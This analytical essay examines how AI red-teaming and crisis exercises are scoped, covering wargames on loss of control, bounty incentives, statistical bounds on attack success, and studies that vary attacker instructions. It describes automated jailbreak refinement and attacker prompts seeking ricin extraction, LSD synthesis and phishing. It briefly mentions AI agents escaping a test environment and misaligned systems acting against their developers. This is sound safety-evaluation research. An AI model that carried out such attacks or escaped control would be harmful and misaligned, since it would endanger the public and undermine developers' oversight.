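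The scenario began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The organisers later added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. Teams discussed how to verify intelligence, what response would be proportionate, how to contain the problem, and what the legal and ethical limits were. Of these topics, only containment is especially close to loss of control. The others would come up in almost any international crisis.

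The simulation seems to have ended up as practice in making decisions under uncertainty across several government agencies, triggered by a loss of control. That was reasonable if the organisers wanted participants to experience the confusion of a crisis, and their stated aims included having people coordinate across departments and assess incomplete information. It was less suited to finding out how anyone would regain control of the system. The difference matters because the institute planned to use the results in research on loss of control and human oversight.

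One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such contingencies. His remark is useful evidence of how unprepared he felt, but it does not establish that the government has no plans. The institute concluded that current models of crisis response may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. It does not report how many people took part or how long they played, so readers cannot estimate how much time each added problem received.

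Whether an addition belongs in a scenario depends partly on whether it would still matter if the target risk were the only danger. In Robot Insurgency, the attacker's identity would still matter. Foreign interference at the laboratory might too, if the apparent loss of control could really be sabotage. A Chinese AGI discovery is harder to justify, because it would be a crisis even if the laboratory had never lost control.

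RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare games covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers again played the Principals Committee. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and about AI safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

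In RAND's games, AI is the cause of the public grievance and the target of the attacks, but the crisis can occur without any AI system failing. The games mainly exercised the government's response to foreign influence and sabotage. Players had trouble attributing the campaign quickly, found gaps between federal and state authorities, and wanted better ways to work with allies. A campaign built around another grievance might have produced similar findings. The games suited RAND's aim of studying how an adversary could exploit domestic unrest, but they should not count as rehearsals for an AI system going wrong.

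Players concluded that hostile narratives succeeded because the people they targeted already distrusted the government and AI companies, and that the narratives did not have to be convincing. This finding needs particular caution because it is the players' informed interpretation of a scenario that already included a campaign exploiting existing grievances. The games did not measure what real members of the public would believe.

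RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario centres on the threat from a rival's AI. It opens with American intelligence learning that China has an AI system that can find and repair flaws in software, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of six sessions in 2025. The United States begins to lose its secret access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit Taiwan and American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications, and players had to consider whether China, an AI beyond its operators' control or a third party was responsible. Many favoured aggressive action, including sabotage of the Chinese system, because they feared that the United States would otherwise lose its chance.

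### Naming the cause, and pooling the results

Organisers can specify the cause of an incident in the scenario. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks.

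The threat model in this exercise included an actor, a means and a harm, so officials had more room to discuss what to do about the misuse and less reason to practise working out what kind of crisis they were in. Shamir and colleagues also had an educational aim, to help senior officials engage practically with emerging AI risks. For people who may never have dealt with an AI incident, a scenario with a clear cause is probably a better introduction than one with four competing explanations.

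RAND has since combined results from different scenarios. Its *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. These games used five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, an energy crisis in Europe, and Business and Civil Society. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal effects also draws on 26 games and includes Business and Civil Society, so RAND has used one scenario as evidence on two different risks.

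This reuse takes no time from the players, because it happens after the game. It can also strengthen a finding. If players facing an energy crisis and players facing a cyberattack both ask for a way to shut down an AI system, the need probably does not depend on one storyline. However, readers could mistake 26 games in which loss of control came up for 26 games about loss of control. A pooled attack success rate has a similar problem, because it is a poor measure of any one category of harm. A count of the minutes or decisions devoted to the risk in each scenario would be more informative than the number of games.

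### A general governance exercise and a single failure

*Test your scenario* (2026), a facilitator guide that Australia's National AI Centre wrote for ordinary organisations, offers a choice of three scenarios. In one, a chatbot gives customers misleading information. In another, a recruitment tool raises concerns about discrimination. In the third, someone has used generative AI to draft a grant application that contains inaccurate citations and claims.

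Each session takes 60 minutes and involves three to five people, including the facilitator, who need not be an expert. The guide allots ten minutes to the briefing, ten to a first discussion, 30 to injects and ten to agreeing on actions. The centre wants users to apply its recommended AI practices, test how their organisation would respond, find gaps in its policies and settle on improvements. At the end, they should have at most three priority issues and one to three actions they could realistically make progress on within a few months.

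The centre keeps the discussion on governance, meaning who is accountable, who makes decisions and who oversees the system. It expects participants in the chatbot scenario to start fixing the tool or blaming the vendor, and tells facilitators to bring them back to accountability, oversight and harm to customers. Facilitators should avoid technical detail altogether. If someone says they would check the policy, the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where the organisation keeps it.

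An exercise about the chatbot failure alone would need some of that technical detail. Its players would have to work out how staff could notice the wrong answers, who could take the chatbot offline, how long that would take and how to find the customers who had relied on it. They might never discuss who approved the purchase. The National AI Centre treats technical discussion as a distraction from the main question, but a team that has to stop the chatbot would need to focus on the technical details.

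The guide is one of the few published designs with written instructions on which tempting subject the facilitator should steer the group away from. The method is plausible and costs nothing, but the guide includes no results, so it provides no evidence of whether facilitators succeed or whether groups miss technical problems because a facilitator has moved them on. The centre tells participants that the session is for learning, not assessment, so completing one does not prove that an organisation could handle the failure.

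### AI companies and the aftermath of a catastrophe

AI companies have published much less about their own rehearsals. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. The executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might start when AI agents escape from a company's internal test environment, or when a criminal finds an unexpected use for an available model.

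The companies' technical response to such an event would be to stop the agents or block the criminal, work out what had happened and help the victims restore their systems. Their political response would be to deal with an angry public and a Congress that might want to shut AI development down. Curi writes almost entirely about the political response. She reports that the planning includes red-teaming for worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on a race to educate members of Congress. Executives do not expect regulation to pass now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. They also assume that Democrats would move quickly against AI after the midterm elections but would face obstacles, such as the economy's dependence on AI investment.

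OpenAI told Curi that it holds preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI did not confirm that its exercises concern Congress or a public revolt, and it may be describing technical rehearsals that have little to do with the planning in the rest of the article.

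A rehearsal devoted to Congress is appropriate if the target risk is a political backlash, but if the target risk is a catastrophic cyberattack, it focuses on the consequences for the company instead of the harm to everyone else. Curi gives no date, length or list of players for any exercise, so readers cannot tell from her report which risk the exercises targeted. Nor can they conclude that the companies neglect technical drills, which the companies might keep secret for good reasons, such as to avoid revealing weaknesses to attackers.

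Later coverage by NDTV, Tom's Hardware (*Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*) and Entrepreneur (*AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*) adds little and does not corroborate Axios's account of the planning, because all three rely on it. The story also changed slightly in Tom's Hardware, which says the scenarios deal with how to educate Congress after a major incident, whereas Curi describes an effort that is already under way.

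The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, do not require developers to rehearse their incident response. The EU act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial tests and to track and report serious incidents. The California act requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents and to report those incidents to the state. CISA's playbook is voluntary. Somani and colleagues argue that comprehensive emergency response protocols could help reduce the risk from loss of control, but a company could write such a protocol without ever practising it or testing how long its staff would take to shut a model down.

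## Why extra goals might crowd out the main risk, and why they might help

Published accounts of AI exercises seldom record how testers split their time between aims, so much of the reasoning about competing goals comes from theory developed for other settings. Economists have studied how people divide their effort when an employer can measure only some of what they do, and psychologists have studied how adding a second goal to an activity changes people's view of it.

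### Rewards for the task that is easy to count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who gives one worker several tasks. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so the teacher has a reason to teach what the tests cover and neglect the rest.

In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and each additional unit of effort is harder than the last. The employer benefits from every task but sees only noisy measurements of some. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus, α, for each unit of measured performance. The worker dislikes risk, and a bonus based on noisy measurements makes income less certain. The employer chooses the bonus that maximizes their combined value, knowing that the worker will divide the effort in whatever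 way benefits the worker most.

If there are two tasks, both get some effort, and the employer can measure only the first, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

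The sign of C₁₂ matters most here. Suppose that B₁ is 1, B₂ is 3 and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, so the tasks compete. The top line is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the best bonus is negative and the employer would do better to discourage the measured task. If C₁₂ is instead minus half of C₂₂, effort on one task makes the other easier. The top line becomes 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and a bonus for the measured task helps both. In this model, a second task therefore does harm only if it competes with the first for effort.

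Holmstrom and Milgrom get a starker result for a home builder. The employer can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. Both draw on the same pool of effort. Any bonus for speed then moves all of the builder's effort to speed, so the best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the builder does not mind risk. The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks.

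A red team that earns a bonus for each finding has the same incentive problem as the teacher. Suppose a company pays $50 for every confirmed harmful output. A tester who can elicit an insult every ten minutes earns $300 an hour. If it takes 40 hours on average to get the model to help with a weapon, a tester looking for that harm earns $1.25 an hour. The company could make the average pay equal by offering $12,000 for a weapon finding, but the tester might then go weeks without income and demand even more for bearing that risk. If the safeguards work, the company needs careful searches that find nothing, but it can't easily pay for them because they look much like idleness.

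A leaderboard could have the same effect if testers care about their rank. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused a template when they were paid per completed task, which fits the same pattern.

The problem can arise even without a secondary objective. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to a single task with several dimensions, such as the volume and quality of a factory's output. A red team that had only the weapon question to answer but was scored on each finding might submit forty versions of one weak result. Conversely, a team on fixed pay could pursue two objectives without this distortion if someone told it how to divide its time.

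Besides fixed pay, the model supports restricting the competing task or giving it to someone else. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should make one person responsible for each task, with the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in the other. In red-teaming, that might mean paying outside testers a bounty for any flaw they find while salaried specialists work on the target risk.

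The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is indirect. For example, electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, instead of independent representatives, when individual sales were hard to measure. A laboratory experiment by Ballard and colleagues, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Through the Goal Post*, is closer to the problem of divided effort. Participants prioritised a second goal less often as the reward for the first one rose. However, when the task was to avoid an outcome, they still favoured the more difficult goal even if a single goal could earn them the full reward. Testers who see the target risk as a disaster they must prevent may likewise keep working on it when easier work is better rewarded.

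### A second goal can make an activity seem less useful

A second goal might do harm even when no pay is involved. *The Dilution Model* (Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski, 2007) argues that adding goals to an activity makes it seem less useful for each of them. Its explanation is that people associate an activity with the goals it serves, and each new goal weakens the activity's association with the others. People also treat a strong association as a sign that the activity works, so they see exercise as less useful for losing weight if they hear that it also slows ageing.

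This kind of dilution is a change in belief. A red team does not lose an hour of testing just because its sponsor also wants publicity. The extra goal weakens the test only if the belief changes what someone does. For example, a head of security might give fewer hours to a weapon test that the company also describes as a training day, because it sounds less serious. That is plausible, but ratings of everyday products and activities cannot show how often it happens.

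*When thinking about goals undermines goal pursuit* (Fishbach and Choi, 2012) found that people who thought about what an activity would achieve were more inclined to take it up but less persistent at it. The kind of goal also matters. Vansteenkiste, Simons and colleagues found that learners performed better and persisted longer when told that an activity served both an extrinsic goal, such as earning money, and an intrinsic one, such as personal growth, than when told only of the extrinsic goal. *Beyond Goal Commitment* reports that people who expected to reach their main goal gave higher ratings to activities that served several goals, so a confident team may have less trouble with a second aim.

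Research on how people choose between methods may be more relevant to planners. In *The multifinality constraints effect*, Köpetz, Faber and colleagues (2011) note that people with several goals can avoid a conflict by choosing something that advances all of them, but that fewer options do this. They investigated this narrowing in five experiments. A company that wants its weapon test to be publishable and open to newcomers might rule out secret technical material and attacks that take a specialist weeks. The testers could still spend every hour on the target risk, but they would do so without their best methods.

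UCLA Anderson Review's *Free Shipping* describes six experiments in which people put less time and money into something they saw as a step towards another goal. Testers might similarly put less effort into a weapon test if their managers present it as a step towards a safety certificate. *Goals as Excuses or Guides* (Fishbach and Dhar, 2005) reports four studies in which a sense of progress on one goal freed people to pursue others that conflicted with it. A team that has had a productive morning on the target risk might therefore feel entitled to spend the afternoon on something else.

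These psychology studies mostly concern individuals making personal choices, whereas red-teamers have contracts, schedules and managers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model probably better predicts how testers will spend their hours, because it deals with paid work. The psychology studies may be more useful for understanding why organisers choose a convenient method over a better one.

### What 20 failed attempts can rule out

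Suppose that every attempt has the same chance, p, of eliciting the target harm, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If a team makes 200 attempts on the target risk and all of them fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1.5 percent. If it spends 180 of those attempts on other harms, the remaining 20 give a bound of about 15 percent (13.9 percent by the exact formula). The other 180 may have produced dozens of findings about insults and stereotypes, but these don't lower the bound for the target risk. They could raise concern about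 the target risk if one of them revealed a way round the safeguards that works for every kind of request.

If an attack works on average once in 20 tries, a team that makes 20 attempts has a 36 percent chance of missing it. With 200 attempts, the chance falls to about one in 28,500.

However, moving 20 of the 200 attempts to a side task raises the bound only from 1.5 to 1.7 percent, and moving 100 raises it to 3 percent. Planners therefore have little reason to forbid a small side task, though each further attempt they move raises the bound by more. Even 1.5 percent is not especially low, since at that rate an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect 15 successes.

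All these figures depend on the attempts being independent, but a capable attacker bases each attempt on the results of earlier ones. Many attempts may also be versions of the same idea. If the 200 attempts consist of 20 ideas, each in ten wordings, and all ten wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has made only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound on an idea's chance of success is about 15 percent.

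An attacker who learns between attempts causes a different problem. The attacker might spend 199 attempts finding out what the model refuses, with no chance of success, and then make a final attempt with a 90 percent chance. All 200 would still fail one time in ten, so a clean record cannot rule out such an attacker at the 95 percent level. The average chance of success over the 200 attempts is only 0.45 percent, well within the bound. But the company needs to know how likely the last, best-informed attempt is to succeed, and the bound on the average is almost no help with that.

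Counting whole campaigns is safer than counting single attempts. If 20 comparable teams work separately and each fails in all ten of its attempts, the company can put an upper bound of about 15 percent on the share of such teams that would succeed with the same time and tools. This is a weaker claim than a bound of 1.5 percent per attempt, but it does not require the attempts within a team to be independent.

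Testers also benefit from adapting. Twenty attempts by a specialist who learns from each refusal may be more likely to find a weakness than 200 from a fixed list. The number of attempts therefore doesn't fully measure effort, and cutting a specialist's time may reduce the chance of finding a weakness by more than the formula suggests.

### Arguments for several goals, and replies to them

One reason to look beyond a single risk, as with open briefs, is to catch failures that nobody predicted. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) add in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that testers may not know how to look for failures that appear only in rare or critical situations. They also point out that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is the AI model or ordinary software. A company that tests only whether its customer-service agent refuses bad requests could miss a badly protected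 database that the agent can read.

The database example supports giving testers a free choice of methods more than it supports adding goals. A thief who wants account details will take any route to them, and a red team with that one target can do the same. Sinha and colleagues favour realistic threat models that lead testers to the most dangerous weaknesses. However, this argument does not cover harms that nobody has thought of, which require an open search. Moving 20 of 200 attempts to that search barely weakens the evidence on the target risk, so an organisation can usually include some open search, preferably with a separate budget.

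Extra goals can help in incident exercises because many skills are useful in every crisis. Staff who have practised waking the right executive at 3 a.m. will need that skill whether the agent has leaked account details or started deleting files. Escalation and containment can be complements, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, because an engineer who reaches the right person sooner can revoke the agent's credentials sooner.

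But an hour spent drafting a press statement does not help the engineer revoke anything. Communication belongs in a containment exercise only as far as containment depends on it, and beyond that it takes time from the technical steps. Organisers with several aims can easily choose it anyway, since telephone calls and briefings fit almost any scenario, while the technical steps are specific to one system. As a result, participants could practise announcing a leak even though none of them knew how to stop it.

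Extra aims can also attract money that pays for more testing of the target risk, even if that risk gets a smaller share of the effort. Suppose a company can afford only 50 attempts on its own, all on its target risk. If they all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 6 percent. A sponsor who wants a public event offers to fund 400 attempts, 100 of them on the target risk. The target risk now gets only a quarter of the attempts, but if all 100 fail, the upper bound drops to 3 percent.

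This works only if the 100 attempts take place and are about as good as the original 50. A sponsor can judge attendance and press coverage more easily than the evidence about the weapon. If the event runs late and the target risk gets only 20 attempts, the bound rises to 15 percent, which is worse than if the company had turned the money down. Newcomers may also make weaker attempts than the specialists they replace. Organisers who accept a sponsor's aims therefore need to reserve time and suitable testers for the target risk beforehand.

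Another worry is that people who rehearse the same incident repeatedly memorize the steps. An engineer might become very fast at revoking one set of credentials but freeze when a different set leaks. In related research described by Columbia Business School, which included 12 studies in areas such as healthy eating and investing, people who had set a goal and begun to make progress were less likely to switch to a better method when one became available. The effect was stronger for numerical goals. A team with a ten-minute target might likewise keep refining a slow procedure and never try a faster one.

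An organisation can vary the incident without changing the target risk. The agent could leak data through email in one drill and through a connected application in the next, with containment as the objective both times. But if staff contain the second leak faster, the organisation cannot be sure whether they have improved or the second leak was easier to stop.

### Present harms or catastrophic ones

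People who agree that an exercise should have one target may still disagree about what it should be. Some would prioritize harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud and dangerous advice, because these have identifiable victims, testers can compare their findings with real cases, and fixing them helps people immediately. Others would start with catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack, because a pathogen cannot be recalled the way a company can withdraw a biased recruitment tool after the first complaints.

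Much of the dispute is about probability. Suppose that one harm will certainly affect 1,000 people and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of affecting ten million. The second affects 10,000 people on average, so it looks like the better target. If its chance is really one in a million, the average falls to ten people and the first harm looks far more important. Nobody can confidently tell which estimate is right, and a red-team exercise will not settle the question. Even to bound the success rate of a single attempt at one in 100,000, a team would need about 300,000 independent attempts that all fail.

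Advocates of the catastrophic target can reply that an exercise can test one step an attacker would need, without estimating the chance of the whole disaster. For example, a few specialists can usefully test whether the model gives working help with a step at which most would-be attackers fail. The result is only as relevant as the threat model that identified that step.

The two categories also overlap and change. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and these attacks could be catastrophic if they reached power or water systems. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misaligned systems, meaning those that act autonomously against their developers' intentions, appeared to pose very little risk at the time. They added that this risk might grow as AI agents became more capable. An organisation that chose its targets based on that judgement would have to review them whenever it gave its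 agents more access.

An employer deciding whether to adopt a recruitment tool would naturally test it for discrimination, while a developer deciding whether to release a very capable model has good reason to test whether it helps with weapons or large cyberattacks. If an organisation needs to study both kinds of harm, it should give each its own time and testers. In a shared exercise that rewards findings, testers can find evidence of bias in an afternoon but may work on the catastrophic risk for weeks and have nothing to report, so they could neglect it even if everyone involved considers it more important.

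## Experiments and comparisons that vary the instructions

Feffer and colleagues followed their 2026 review with a simulation to find out how much the wording of instructions matters by itself. They used AI models as attackers and changed only the attacker's instructions about what to look for, keeping the attacker, the attack method and the scoring constant.

### How the simulation worked

The researchers started from five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had given to human testers. A language model rewrote each set to name a new risk while keeping most of its structure, so every variant resembled instructions an organiser might give.

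The new risks covered three domains (autonomy harm, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the low level named only the domain, the medium level named loss of life, and the high level added a request for instructions for making the poison ricin. Combining five templates, three domains and three levels gave 45 sets of instructions.

A small language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, read each set and wrote 100 attack prompts. The prompts did not work as written, so the researchers refined them with an existing method called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, in which the attacker keeps rewriting a prompt in response to a score for the target's last answer. They tested the attacks on five models that anyone can download: three from Mistral, GLM-4.7-Flash itself, and a compressed version of the larger GLM-5.2. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 were valid after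 the researchers dropped those in which a model's response had failed.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash acted as judge. It rated each response from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success. The researchers then fitted a mixed model, a regression that in simplified form looks like this:

log[p / (1 − p)] = baseline + detail + length + examples + definitions + domain + template + target

Here p is the chance that an attack succeeds. The terms from detail to definitions estimate the effect of each property of the instructions. The last three terms let the baseline vary between risk domains, templates and target models, so that one highly vulnerable model does not distort the comparison.

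### More detail did not reliably bring more successes

Across all domains, the success rate was 0.183 at low detail, 0.161 at medium and 0.173 at high. The differences are statistically significant but small, at most about two successes per 100 attacks. The pattern also differed between domains.

| Domain | Low detail | Medium detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Loss of control over one's decisions, identity or output: 0.192 | Misuse of intellectual property: 0.189 | The same, with copying from the novel *Snow Crash* as an example: 0.153 |
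| Physical | Injury or damage to property: 0.146 | Loss of life: 0.131 | The same, with making ricin as an example: 0.125 |
| Psychological | Damage to mental health: 0.207 | Self-harm: 0.160 | The same, with a knife injury as an example: 0.227 |

Feffer and colleagues offer two explanations for the falling rates. Naming a severe harm can make a well-guarded model refuse, and a narrow target can leave the attacker fewer ideas to try.

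The refusal explanation fits GLM-5.2, whose success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9 percent at low detail to 5.1 at medium and 5.3 at high. The rate fell when the instructions narrowed from physical harm in general to loss of life, and adding ricin did not lower it further. On Mistral's largest model in the test, the rate for physical harm instead rose with detail, from 11.5 to 15.7 percent. The explanation about fewer ideas also has mixed support, because autonomy rates fell steadily in only two of the five models.

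The levels also differ in more than detail. At the low level of the autonomy domain, an attacker might try to make a model forbid users to edit their own text. At the high level, an attacker might ask for a chapter of a novel. If the second kind of attack fails more often, the models may have better protection against copying novels. To isolate the effect of detail, the researchers would have had to describe the same harm in more and less detail.

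Even so, the GLM-5.2 result is a reason not to judge a scope by its number of findings. If a company needs to know whether a model will help someone make ricin, broad instructions about physical harm might produce more successes, but some would have nothing to do with ricin. One prompt the attacker wrote from such instructions asked for the best way to break into a house at night. A precise brief would address the company's question more directly, even if the model refused most of the requests.

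### Length, examples and definitions

Instruction length was the strongest predictor of success in the mixed model. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate (0.192), followed by short (0.180) and medium ones (0.149). After adjustment for domain, template and target, short instructions did best and medium ones still did worst. The researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge, and that long ones supply material for a cover story.

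Instructions with examples succeeded more often than those without, at a rate of 0.217 compared with 0.144. Instructions that defined harm succeeded less often than those that didn't, at 0.151 compared with 0.187. Feffer and colleagues reason that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may provoke a refusal.

The results on length, examples and definitions are weaker evidence than those on domain and detail, because the researchers deliberately assigned domain and detail but only recorded the other three in the texts they had. Among the five templates, only Anthropic's and the UK institute's contained examples, and only Meta's and the UK institute's defined the harm. The finding on definitions therefore comes from comparing two templates with three others, and this small number limits the evidence even with thousands of attacks.

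Any other peculiarity of a template could produce the same result. For example, Meta's instructions also told testers to avoid clearly offensive wording in their own messages. One prompt that the attacker wrote from the Meta version for loss of life read, in full, "I've been polite and friendly." The attacker seems to have treated the rule about wording as the task, and prompts like that would lower the success rate whether or not the instructions defined any harm.

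The researchers also repeated the experiment with an unnamed commercial frontier model as the attacker instead of GLM-4.7-Flash. More attacks succeeded, and length and detail still mattered, but the overall tests for examples and definitions were no longer statistically significant. Both effects were strong again once the researchers removed the term for differences between templates. They present this as a fix for overlapping terms, which is reasonable, but it also lets any other difference between the five templates count as an effect of examples or definitions.

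When the frontier model was the only target, length had no detectable effect, and the effects of detail and examples were barely statistically significant. An organiser could reasonably try adding examples to a brief, since this takes little effort. The evidence does not justify removing definitions of harm, which human testers and judges may need in order to agree on what counts as a finding.

### Whether the choice of risk matters as much as the model

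Feffer and colleagues compare how much the instructions and the system under test affect the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A typical shift (one standard deviation) in risk domain multiplies these odds by about 1.24, and a typical shift in target model multiplies them by about 1.31.

An attack with a 17 percent chance of success has odds of 0.17/0.83, or about 0.205. Multiplying those odds by 1.24 raises the chance to about 20 percent, and multiplying them by 1.31 raises it to about 21 percent. From this, the researchers conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model it tests.

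That conclusion depends heavily on which models they chose. When they added the frontier model as a sixth target, the standard deviation between targets rose from 0.273 to 1.742 on the regression's scale, which means a typical shift in target multiplies the odds by about 5.7. The choice of risk could match that only if its effect had also grown enormously. The figure of 1.24 is also uncertain, because it comes from only three domains.

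### What a success rate reveals about coverage

Feffer and colleagues infer from these results that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". Part of this is true without any experiment, because testers can't show that a harm is absent if they never look for it. Readers also can't know what the testers looked for when a report leaves out the instructions.

But the simulation measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different harms they covered. Suppose one set of instructions produces 20 successes in 100 attempts, all versions of the same bomb recipe, and another produces 15 that each reveal a different harm. The first set has the higher success rate even though the second covers far more harms. The difference between domains has the same limitation, since it may show only that some harms are easier to elicit than others.

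The researchers could test their inference with the data they have. They could sort the successful attacks (roughly 3,600, based on the rates) by type of harm, regardless of what the instructions had asked for, and count how many types each set of instructions uncovered. For now they offer a few paired examples. With the same target, domain and level of detail, the Gray Swan template led to a prompt that cast the model as a forum moderator searching for distressed users, while the Anthropic template led to one that cast it as a therapist with a distressed client. The examples show that a template can change the content of an attack, but not how often it does.

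For an exercise with one target risk, a more serious problem is that the success rate can include findings about other risks. The judge was instructed to check whether a response broke ethical, legal or safety guidelines and carried out the attacker's task, but not whether the task was related to the risk in the original instructions. When given a brief about copyright, the attacker wrote prompts on how to synthesise LSD and how to steal credit card details with a phishing kit. If a target model complied, the analysis could count that as a success for autonomy harm. The published examples do not show how common this drift was, or how much of it remained after the prompts were later rewritten.

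The rate also gives the same weight to every response that the judge marked as harmful, regardless of severity. One such response filled in a branding form for an energy drink with Red Bull's name and a description of its logo. Another gave technical detail on extracting ricin, presented as a scene in a novel.

Judge errors could also explain some of the differences, because the same judge may make more mistakes in one domain than in another. Suppose 10 percent of attacks truly succeed in each of two domains and the judge recognises 90 percent of those successes. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of the failures in one domain and 10 percent in the other, the measured success rates will be 13.5 and 18 percent. That gap is twice the gap between low and medium detail in the pooled results.

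Feffer and colleagues cite Chouldechova and colleagues' warning about comparing success rates, and treat the rate as a rough guide to where results differ. They also point out that when an exercise finds little harm, rewriting the instructions can change the results and takes almost no extra resources. This advice needs the same caution, because an organiser who judges each rewrite by the total success rate could broaden the target until it includes easier harms. A rewrite improves the exercise only if it yields better evidence on the target risk.

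### Google DeepMind's comparison of human exercises

The simulation may be a poor guide to how people respond to instructions, because people, unlike models, can get bored, rush to earn more or avoid subjects they find distressing. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from Google DeepMind, describes 8,360 conversations that 225 human red-teamers held with a proprietary model in January 2024.

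Software assembled the instructions for each conversation from up to five parts. The instructions specified which safety rule the tester should make the model break, how aggressively to try, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up facts. The tester then chose a topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the software also picked a demographic group to target, defined by race, gender or both. The project paid testers for their time, so they had no reason to rush. Conversations averaged about 16 turns.

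Weidinger and colleagues wanted to know whether such specific instructions gave them more control over what testers explored. They took random samples of up to 4,000 conversations each from STAR, Anthropic's 2022 exercise and the 2023 DEF CON event, and also used conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. A program placed conversations with similar content close together on a map and divided the map into 20 clusters, which two reviewers labelled.

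Three of the clusters concern prejudice against demographic groups. The counts give the following shares of each sample:

| Sample | Gender or race bias | Racism | Demographic hate | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 25% | 16% | 10% | 51% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 2% | 9% | 15% |
| DEF CON | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Flagged by users | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6% |

STAR's instructions particularly emphasized hate speech and stereotypes, so the 51 percent figure mainly indicates that testers did roughly what the instructions asked. This is still useful to know because testers can drift from their task, as the Anthropic crowdworkers did with their templates. However, nearly all of STAR's lead over the Anthropic data is in the clusters on bias and racism, while the shares on demographic hate are almost the same.

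The figures cannot show that structured instructions caused the difference. Anthropic asked for almost any kind of harmful behaviour and did not aim to spend half its effort on prejudice. The exercises also differed in the models tested, the people involved, their pay and the length of conversations, and they took place over a period of rapid change. The style of a model's replies may also affect where a conversation appears on the map. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they compared existing datasets rather than running a controlled experiment.

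They also conclude, more boldly, that the looser exercises ended up clustering in areas that were not key targets, particularly malicious use and the release of personal data. That is doubtful, at least for Anthropic. The largest cluster in its sample, with 21 percent of the conversations, consists of requests for help with malicious acts. But Anthropic's instructions, which Feffer and colleagues reprint, suggested asking the AI for help with something illegal, such as robbing a bank, and many testers may have taken the suggestion. Similarly, a cluster about mathematics contains 359 conversations from DEF CON, seven from Anthropic and one from STAR, which looks more like the result of an assigned task than of free choice.

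The counts also don't suggest that STAR had broader coverage overall. Its three largest clusters contain 56 percent of its conversations, compared with 52 percent for Anthropic and 43 percent for DEF CON. The boundaries between clusters are somewhat arbitrary, so the small gap between STAR and Anthropic means little. A team that wants to focus on a chosen risk would want some concentration anyway. Weidinger and colleagues make the more defensible point that specific instructions let organisers choose where conversations concentrate.

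### Hitting the assigned rule or any rule

STAR is also one of the few papers to measure how much a success rate depends on whether off-target findings count. Weidinger and colleagues compared testers who belonged to the demographic group they were attacking with testers who did not. Among testers who belonged to the group, 41 percent of attacks got the model to break any rule, but only 26 percent got it to break the rule named in the instructions. For the other testers, the figures were 35 and 29 percent.

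Which group did better therefore depends on the measure. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the results give no reason to prefer one kind of tester. But in both groups, a noticeable share of the apparent successes did not answer the assigned question. An organiser who reported only the larger figure would overstate what the testers had learned about the target.

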